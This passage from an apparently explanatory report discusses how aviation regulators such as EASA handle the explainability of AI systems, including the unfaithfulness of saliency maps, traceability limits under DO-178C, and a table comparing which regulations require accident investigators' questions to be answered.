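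EASA does not require particular explanation methods, partly because of the state of research. It calls its list of methods illustrative, says the list applies particularly to image networks, and expects better practices to emerge. Research on saliency maps supports this caution. If EASA had required saliency maps, a developer could have complied by using guided backpropagation, which failed Adebayo's randomisation test.

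Users also differ in the explanations they need. In Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility*, EASA's François Triboulet argues that explainability has to serve flight crews, controllers, maintainers, developers, certification authorities and safety investigators. EASA (2026), in a paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, concludes that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context". It also argues for proportionality, so that a tool whose output somebody fully checks may need less evidence than one people rely on directly.

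The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants a firmer limit. It told Halldale that systems are unsuitable for safety-critical aviation if nobody can understand or track their inputs, processing and decisions. Taken literally, this would exclude most neural networks, including one that only recognises a runway in a camera image. The limit would be easier to defend if it applied only to functions where an interpretable design performs equally well, which is also where Rudin would ban black boxes.

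*Explainable AI* (2026) argues that certifiers should look at explanations as well as performance, because good test results are valid only within limits and leave failure modes, hidden biases and liability unclear. This criticism of performance tests is sound, but explanations would improve certification only if they were faithful.

DO-178C, the usual standard for aircraft software, requires engineers to trace requirements to code and back. This doesn't work for a trained network, because nobody wrote the weights to meet individual requirements. *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness* (2026) argues that neither EASA's proposal nor ED-324, an aviation AI standard due in December 2026, gives a criterion for judging whether the document that governs an AI system is complete. After an accident, investigators might therefore be unable to tell whether the developer had accepted a behaviour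 or never considered it.

Regulators could answer much of this criticism without choosing an explanation method, by requiring developers to test whichever one they use and report how often it fails. For the air traffic software, developers could delete the aircraft named as the reason for the advice and report how often the advice stays the same. Regulators could also require developers to keep a copy of every deployed version, so that investigators could apply a better method when one becomes available.

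None of the laws and standards below requires a developer to establish which of an AI system's internal steps produced its decision in an accident. For those that are voluntary or still in draft, the entries show what a developer would have to answer if it followed them.

| Instrument | Status in October 2026 | Question it requires an answer to | Questions it helps with |
|---|---|---|---|
| EASA concept paper, Issue 02 | Voluntary, unless EASA uses it in a special condition | What did the system do, and when? | What did it take the situation to be? Would it do the same again? |
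| EASA's NPA 2025-07 | Draft | What did the system do, and when? | Depends on the final text |
| EASA concept paper, proposed Issue 03 | Draft | Probably the same as Issue 02 | Probably the same as Issue 02 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Binding law, with duties starting in December 2027 and August 2028 | What did the system do, and when? (events relevant to risk and monitoring) | What would have changed the outcome? (only whether the system contributed) |
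| UN Regulation 157 | Binding in countries that apply it | What did the system do, and when? | Would it do the same again? (software version) |
| New UN rules on automated driving | Not yet binding | What did the system do, and when? | Would it do the same again? (reports from other cars) |
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary | Depends on the level chosen | What would have changed the outcome? Which internal steps produced it? (higher levels only) |
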